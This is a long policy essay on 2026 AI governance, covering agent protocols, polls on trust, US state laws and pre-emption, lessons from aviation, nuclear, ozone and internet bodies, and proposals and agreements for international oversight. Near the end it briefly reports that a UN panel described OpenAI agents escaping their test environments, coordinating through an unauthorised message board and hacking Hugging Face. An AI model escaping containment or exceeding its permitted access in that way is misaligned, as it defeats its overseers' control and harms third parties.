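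A patient's agent that books a scan may have to deal with the hospital's booking system and the insurer's agent. Both must be able to check whom the patient's agent represents and what it may agree to. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe two protocols that meet part of this need. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol lets agents find each other and hand over tasks, using a published "card" that lists each agent's abilities and how to verify it. But agents rarely leave a secure record of who authorised what. If the hospital's agent passes a task to a second agent, which then deletes some records, the hospital may be unable to prove who authorised the deletion.

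NIST plans to support industry-led standards, help open-source developers maintain shared protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. It asked for public comments, with deadlines in March and April, and scheduled meetings on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients that institutions that join early may shape the standards before those standards influence purchasing rules and supervisors. That advice is sensible, but it also shows how incumbents come to write standards, since a start-up with ten employees can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings.

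The initiative also has a national purpose. NIST speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance", and FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, presents it as a response to China. Other governments may be reluctant to adopt a standard that NIST promotes in terms of U.S. dominance. If China promotes a rival standard, companies could face a split like the one between GSM and CDMA.

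### What people tell pollsters

Kratsios named a lack of public trust as one of the two main limits on American adoption, and recent polls find distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

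Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found almost as many people excited as nervous about products and services that use AI, and many felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

The most detailed study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it, but researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently. Seventy per cent of respondents said AI regulation was necessary. Slightly more supported international law (76%) than regulation by national governments (69%), and respondents could favour both. This support for international law differs from the American government's view of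 global governance, though "international law" could mean anything from a modest treaty to a world regulator.

The strongest-looking evidence for the trust argument is a survey about willingness to trust AI, which doesn't show how many people would actually use it more. In the survey, by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% agreed that safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The figure was 84% for laws or policies on responsible use, 83% for international standards, and 74% for checks by an independent third party. These totals include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and most people will say yes to a safeguard that has no downside for them.

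Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of who trusts AI. The best predictor was a combined measure of belief that current laws are adequate and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Its link with trust scored 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits and −0.08 for worrying about risks. But the model combines confidence in laws with confidence in companies, hospitals and governments, so it doesn't show what a new law would do. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already like AI may assume that it is properly regulated.

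### Whether oversight changes what people use

Data on how people use AI give the trust argument less support. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Congress passed no general AI law during that period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Evidently many people use tools they don't trust, perhaps because a wrong answer about something like a recipe does them little harm.

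Comparisons between countries don't settle whether common standards speed adoption. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) plots trust in AI against its use at work. The two go together, with India and Nigeria highest on both and Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic low on both. But the three low countries are under the stricter law, the EU AI Act. In Germany, the share of people who thought existing rules were adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the year the Act became law.

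Most of the Act's duties had not started by then. People also cannot be reassured by safeguards they have never heard of, and few people follow AI regulation. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Minderoo, a foundation that favours enforceable rules, reported in its *AI attitudes report* (2026) that only 9% in Australia had heard of the national AI plan or the AI Safety Institute.

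Oversight that customers can see may work better. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that customers began responding to differences in hygiene, so cleaner restaurants gained business. It also reported fewer cases of food poisoning, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this second result did not hold up. So visible grades can change what people buy even when the health effect is doubtful.

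A published test score for scan-reading software might have a similar effect on hospitals. Patients can't judge the software themselves, and a hospital that buys a bad product may face lawsuits, so it has more reason than a chatbot user to wait for outside checks. This seems to me the most plausible form of the trust argument, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests the opposite effect, since managers who read about possible AI rules became less inclined to adopt AI.

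More trust is not always better. Two thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study had relied on AI output without checking it, and over half had made mistakes at work because of AI. A label that made them less careful could increase adoption but also cause harm.

### The quarrel over American state laws

A dispute within the United States also centres on the costs of incompatible rules. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with an extremely large amount of computing power. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

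New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

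None of the three laws requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model, so they don't impose the "50 Approvals" that President Trump complained about. Their duties also overlap. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, so the combined burden is closer to that of the strictest law than to the sum of all three. The burden is heavier where states define terms differently. Colorado's discrimination law, for instance, protects Colorado residents wherever the company is based, so a small firm with customers in many states could have to learn many definitions of a high-risk decision.

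Trump signed the promised executive order on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

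A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Faveri and colleagues note that pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, requires a federal standard that conflicts with state laws, and Congress has not passed one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois acted seven months after the order. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would all leave stronger state laws in place.

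### Can someone reject global rules and want one national rule?

Many opponents of global control want Washington to overrule the states, and some of their reasons are consistent with both positions. Americans can vote out Congress, and the courts can strike down its laws, but Americans have much less influence over a UN body. Someone who cares mainly about democratic accountability can therefore prefer a national rule to a global one. DeSantis can reply that Floridians have even more influence over their own legislature.

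Supporters of federal pre-emption can also consistently want as little regulation as possible and use whichever level of government delivers it. A federal law that only stops states from restricting AI takes power from state governments, not from the companies and hospitals that build and use AI. But if their goal is less regulation, then having 50 different sets of rules is not their real objection. They could show whether uniformity matters to them by saying whether they would accept one strict national law in place of 50 lenient state laws.

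The argument from compliance costs is harder to confine to one country. If different forms in California and New York hurt a start-up, so do different forms in France and Japan. The argument from spillovers also applies between countries. One complaint in the executive order is that some states regulate beyond their borders. Developers tend to release one model nationwide, so a Californian rule can affect Texans who had no vote on it. Canadians could make the same complaint about the American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Both arguments support some coordination above the level of government that made the rule.

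Hayek's argument about local knowledge gives the least support to pre-emption of state laws, because any national rule, strict or lax, would stop Illinois from trying audits while Texas does without them.

Pre-emption could also undermine the trust that Kratsios wants to build. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far. The first view was more common in all 50 states. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. Replacing state safeguards with a weaker federal law would probably not reassure Americans, even if many kept using AI.

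States can remove much of the duplication without giving up their laws. SB 53 lets California accept reports that a developer makes under a federal rule, if that rule is roughly as strict. If New York and Illinois did the same, a developer could file one incident report for all three states, and each state could still set its own fines and decide whether to require audits.

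## Lessons from international bodies in other fields, and proposals modelled on them

Countries have long agreed on shared rules and enforced them separately, much as the three American states could do with incident reports. These arrangements differ widely across civil aviation, nuclear energy, the ozone layer and the internet.

| | Who sets the rule | Who enforces it | What happened to safety | What happened to use |
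|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A UN agency, ICAO | National regulators | Passengers' risk of death fell by about 97% in 50 years | Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold |
| Nuclear energy | A treaty on weapons; national regulators for reactors | IAEA inspectors and the UN Security Council; national regulators | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than many feared | Nuclear power's share of electricity has halved since 1996 |
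| Ozone layer | The treaty's members | National governments, backed by trade bans | Countries phased out about 98% of the harmful chemicals | Refrigeration kept growing with substitutes |
| Internet | Volunteers at the IETF | Nobody | Security holes lasted for decades | About 6 billion people are online |

### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and writes minimum standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. National regulators do the licensing, and ICAO audits them and publishes the results. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the penalties come from other countries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China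 and the EU have similar policies.

In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's safety rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India's government approved hiring 75 more inspectors, which ICAO could not have forced it to do, and the FAA restored the rating in April 2015.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and training probably explain much of this fall. The risk was about 36 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although ICAO's standards apply to both. A common standard evidently achieves little without a competent national regulator.

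Aviation is a counter-example to the strongest claim against central control, that it prevents widespread adoption. Regulators must approve every airliner before it carries passengers, yet people now take more than four billion flights a year. But relying on a single approval can be dangerous. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did, so it helped that other regulators could still decide for themselves.

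The comparison between aviation and AI fails in several ways. A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, but anyone can download an open model without going through a border check. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, and an aircraft design stays in service much longer than an AI model. Trager and colleagues add that the great powers want roughly the same things from aviation, whereas they compete over AI.

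### Nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology since 1957 and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the amounts with official records, and install seals and cameras. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any penalty. The IAEA also publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators license the reactors.

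In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, as do American and Soviet promises to defend their allies. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that finding such programmes has partly depended on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and that countries with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

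Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17.5% in 1996 to about 9%. The IAEA does not limit how many reactors a country builds, so high construction costs and political decisions to close plants better explain the decline. The agency's promotion of nuclear power may, however, have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. An agency that spread advanced AI to poorer countries could face a similar problem.

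Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Chips are the closest thing, and a developer can copy a finished model to a building inspectors have never visited. Regular nuclear inspections are also for countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would need to inspect the leading AI countries, the United States and China, which have the most secrets to lose.

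### The ozone layer

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agree on limits, tighten them as substitutes improve, and enforce them at home. They may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that has spent about $4 billion.

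The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. Consumers gave up very little, because manufacturers found other chemicals, and patients could keep using CFC asthma inhalers until replacements were ready. Regulation did cause a new problem, because some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The members of the Montreal Protocol had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

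The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of the banned chemical CFC-11 than official production figures could explain. Another team traced much of the excess to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell again.

Air sampling cannot detect a secret AI training run. The treaty also covered chemicals that people used only because they were cheap and convenient, whereas a government that gave up frontier models would have no substitute with the same abilities.

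### The internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate. Anyone can help write these standards, and adopting them is voluntary. IETF engineers like to say they believe in "rough consensus and running code", meaning that most participants agree on an idea and somebody has shown that it works.

In the 1980s many governments backed OSI, a set of standards from the official standards bodies that rivalled the internet's. The American government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990. But the internet's standards won because they already worked, while OSI was slow and complicated. This is some of the best historical evidence for permissionless innovation, although public money had paid for much of the early internet.

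Safety is the weak point. Network operators traditionally trusted each other's claims about where to send traffic. In February 2008, a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube at home accidentally sent such a claim to the rest of the world, and the site was largely unreachable for about two hours. The IETF published a partial remedy in 2012, but network operators took until 2024 to register half of the internet's routes under it.

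The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a good model for setting protocols that let AI agents communicate, but a poor one for stopping developers from releasing models that help criminals. Network operators have good reason to follow a compatibility standard, because an operator that ignores it mostly cuts itself off. They have less reason to adopt a security standard, because they pay for it while it largely protects others.

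### Whether treaties achieve their aims

It is easy to pick four cases that suit an argument. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed treaties more systematically in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they screened about 24,000 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of 53 treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better studies.

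Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members wanted, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The worst result was for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them has few consequences.

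Trade treaties have an advantage in enforcement. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that World Trade Organization members exchange concessions, so a country that breaks its promise harms another member, which can bring a case against it. A government that mistreats its own citizens usually doesn't harm other governments so directly.

Outside trade and finance, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28 had any enforcement. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties. Governments may also accept penalties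 mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

The size of the forum may matter too. Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties from economic organisations had better results than those from UN agencies, and that effects were weaker when more countries took part in the talks. Negotiators may have to weaken a text until every country can accept it. If the same is true of AI, a small group would probably write a stronger agreement than all 193 UN members, but it would leave out more of the countries that could cause harm.

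### The Kyoto Protocol as a warning

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel compares fears about advanced AI with the climate debate of the 1990s. He is an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which richer countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Borrowing from the institute's founder, Fred Smith, he asks whether the danger is real, how large it is, and whether a policy can reduce it at a reasonable cost.

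Broughel argues that governments should answer these questions before they choose between prevention by regulation and resilience, which relies on markets and wealth to cope with whatever goes wrong. Prevention tends to make society poorer, and it can increase the danger if a ban stops careful developers and leaves development to rogue states. He considers eight scenarios and finds that resilience is better in four, while either approach could be better in the rest. He concludes that resilience should be the default.

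The count overstates the case for resilience. Few supporters of regulation would dispute the four scenarios that resilience wins, because in them the dangerous AI is impossible, the AI is harmless, or no policy could work. Broughel himself accepts strict rules where harm is likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

He also wrongly says, citing a blog post, that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty. The target was for emissions to average 7% below their 1990 level over 2008–2012. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory put American emissions in 2012 at about 5% above the 1990 level, and they had been higher in the four years before.

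*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part met their obligations, nine of them with the help of credits from elsewhere. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. The United States had stayed out, and the treaty set no limits for China or India. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if every member obeyed it but the leading developers worked in other countries.

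### A scientific panel and shared testing

Many people have proposed international bodies for AI based on these and other precedents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that found seven types, from panels that would only publish reports to laboratories that would build AI themselves.

The least centralised proposal is a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts summarise published research. Martin Rees and two colleagues called for a panel on technological change in March 2023, and the UN now has a panel on AI. Such a panel cannot stop a hospital from buying software, so most objections to central control do not apply to it. It could still be slow or politicised. The IPCC's last full set of reports took about eight years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. An AI panel would also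 depend on companies for much of its evidence.

Governments can go further by testing models together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the example of OpenAI's o1, which American and British government institutes jointly tested before its release in 2024. Each country kept its power to act on the results. Two teams can catch each other's mistakes, but involving both also creates more chances for a company's secrets to leak.

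Testers and regulators also need shared terms for what they find. Mengesha's proposal for a registry of emergency plans draws on the IAEA's standard scale for nuclear incidents and on international health rules, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. OpenAI took 83 days to email Australia about the Medicare breach. But AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks, and there may be less time to learn from the first ones.

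In the summer of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies proposed more formal arrangements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body like FINRA, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that laboratories would give the body new models 30 days before launch, and that it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition for selling in the market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from the start. Stigler's warning about capture applies to both proposals, especially to a body the industry funds.

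In banking, Mehta points to an international body, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks' financial strength and leaves national supervisors to apply them. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that when G7 leaders discussed a forum for AI standards in June 2026, Canada's Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. Neither body can close a bank or guarantee good rules. Before the 2008 crisis, the Basel standards let banks hold too little capital against risky mortgage investments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the AI standards, and that the standards be binding.

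### Certifying countries

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement. An International AI Organization would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and each country would regulate its own companies.

1. Countries with advanced AI set up regulators and agree on minimum standards with other governments.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
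3. The organisation checks whether the country has passed suitable laws and can enforce them. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them chips.
5. To keep its certificate, each country must write these trade restrictions into its own law.

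The last step addresses the problem that outsiders can benefit from other countries' safeguards without adopting any. In the earlier three-country example, the third country gained 1 point whether or not it joined. Suppose a trade ban would take 3 points from it and 0.5 from each of the two members. It would then lose 2 points overall by staying out and gain 1 by joining, so it should join.

If the outsider stays out anyway, the ban leaves each member 0.25 points worse off than it would be with no agreement. Both members would like to drop the ban, and the outsider knows this. But under the fifth step, a member that dropped it would also lose its certificate and its sales to the other member, which makes the threat easier to believe.

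The threat of a ban is much weaker against a country whose products everyone needs. If the outsider were the United States, each member might lose 3 points from a ban but would gain only 0.75 from American membership. Trager and colleagues accept that the system could unravel if a country with a large market left.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. If a company in a certified country built its scan reader on a model from an uncertified country, hospitals in other certified countries could not import it, even if it was good at finding tumours. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Tracing the AI in a product may be even harder because AI now writes so much software.

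Some objections to central control are weaker here than they would be for a global licensing agency. Countries could choose how to meet the standards, and smaller ones could save money by sharing inspectors. But certification is prior approval for a whole country, so a careful company could lose its customers because its government was negligent. The threshold of 10²⁴ calculations also shows how quickly a central rule can become outdated. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over ten times that many.

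In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit. Two of them, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall, later worked on *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes much less: a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas, separate tracks for different participants, and technical meetings on frontier AI. It criticises the summits for still relying on informal arrangements and the host's preferred agenda.

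Companies have since taken up the academics' idea of certification. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios reports that the forum would certify both countries and companies. In June, Amodei had told G7 leaders that cooperation on access to models and trade in chips should exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

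A club of allies could start sooner, and its members would share secrets more willingly. But it would have less legitimacy among non-members and would leave out China, which has the second-largest AI industry. Allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June would have reason to ask who in an American-led forum could cut them off, and how they could appeal.

### An inspection agency

An agency modelled on the IAEA would send its own inspectors into companies and data centres instead of auditing national regulators. In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested such an agency for the most powerful AI. At the New Delhi summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, Altman again said that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His July proposal kept the comparison to the IAEA but put the United States in charge.

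*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Haydn Belfield's plan to combine an international agency with an agreement on secure chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper finds that such plans depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that measure their own use and mathematical proof that a developer followed the rules in training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 plan for American and Chinese negotiations to create an agency by 2028, but warns that AI changes faster than diplomats work.

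This proposal faces more of the objections to central control. Inspectors might need to see how a company trains its models, and a dishonest inspector could pass that knowledge to a rival government. Trager and colleagues preferred national regulators partly for this reason. The IAEA has reduced a similar risk by letting only a few staff see sensitive intelligence, but Trager and colleagues doubt this would fully solve the problem for AI. Thierer's fear of surveillance also applies, though less if inspectors visit only the largest data centres. If the Security Council decided penalties, the United States and China could each veto any against themselves.

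*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still recommends learning from the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical help. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds heavy criticism of an "IAEA for AI". It describes several proposals that instead combine parts of different institutions, an approach that would be closer to Ostrom's polycentric governance.

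### A joint laboratory

The most centralized proposals would have countries build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954. A joint laboratory that did only safety research would not control anyone else's AI development. At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that an international laboratory should be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI.

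A monopoly like that would end the race between developers, but nearly every objection to central control would apply to it. It would try fewer ideas than many separate companies, and if a government or a faction gained control of it, no rival could limit the damage.

Most newer proposals would add a laboratory rather than close the others. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that middle-sized economies could build competitive frontier models if they shared computers, researchers and data. Ben Harack and Lall, who both worked on the certification plan, co-wrote the paper. The Paris Peace Forum, which published the paper's key findings, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

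An AI laboratory run jointly by governments could make control of AI less central, because it would give a hospital in Canada or Kenya a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off alone. But it would be expensive, and its members might argue over where to put the data centres instead of choosing the best site. It could also make the race to develop AI more dangerous by adding a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two bitter rivals to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when no team knows how skilled anyone is.

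Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving development to companies but encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Governments would still set rules for responsible development, and foreign shareholders would be protected from having their shares seized. This would spread the profits without creating a new laboratory or a global regulator. But shareholders want profits, and a foreign investor with a small stake could not have stopped the American order that took Fable offline.

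## What governments have agreed on AI, and what they refuse

Governments have not created any of the stronger bodies that academics and companies have proposed. No international agency can inspect a data centre, certify a country's regulators or stop a developer from releasing a model. But governments signed many weaker texts in 2026. How much control each text establishes depends on who joined, what they promised, and who can punish a member that breaks its promises.

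| Arrangement | Who joined | What they promised | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly reports | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | To meet again in May 2027 | Nobody |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains | Nobody |
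| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | The US and 34 other countries | A pro-growth approach to AI | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | To set up the organisation | Nobody yet |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 ministers | To "aim" at 24 policies | Nobody |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding, but they want compulsory tests | Nobody |
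| US–China channel, September 2026 | Two countries | To set up a channel for AI incidents | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Safety teams and outside auditors | The White House, informally |

As things stand, none of these arrangements can stop a hospital from buying scan-reading software.

### Talks open to every country

The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, which includes a voluntary charter on widening access to AI. A year earlier, the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

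But the administration still rejects some bodies that have no power over anyone. In February the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, presented in July. The panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. It also warned that policymakers need evidence but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear, a problem close to Collingridge's dilemma. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's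 work.

The panel can also give every government the same account of an incident. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Representatives of more than 170 countries came, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU warned of a race to the bottom.

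The meeting's two co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as universal participation, which makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. That fits Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties had weaker effects when more countries joined the talks.

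The most concrete idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), it would probably be most useful for technical work among countries outside the AI contest between the United States and China, since it cannot bind either of them.

### Two rival clubs

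China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which suggests it will promote development more than regulate. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in areas including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

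The US State Department launched the Pax Silica partnership in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement from the summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

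American officials presented the June statement as an alternative to global governance. Jacob Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or the Chinese-led organisation, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Pax Silica involves practical coordination. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned platform that would speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by connecting the systems that customs officers, ports and shippers already use. The State Department would pay for a trial with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and might then extend it to other members. Each country would still run its own customs service.

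Each club's leader has influence over the other members because of what it supplies, not because it has a formal right to command them. CSIS reports that Kratsios wants to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. Such a partner can write its own AI laws but still depends on Washington for chips and models. The June export controls showed that Washington can cut off an ally's access to a model in an evening. Countries that rely on Chinese technology could become similarly dependent on Beijing, though a downloaded open model keeps working whatever its developer's government decides.

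### What the Carolina Principles ask for

The G20, a group of large economies, has endorsed the American approach more formally. Its ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. The 24 principles fall into three groups: research, testing and commercialisation, and adoption. Each group opens with "We aim to", so a government that ignores a principle has not broken a commitment.

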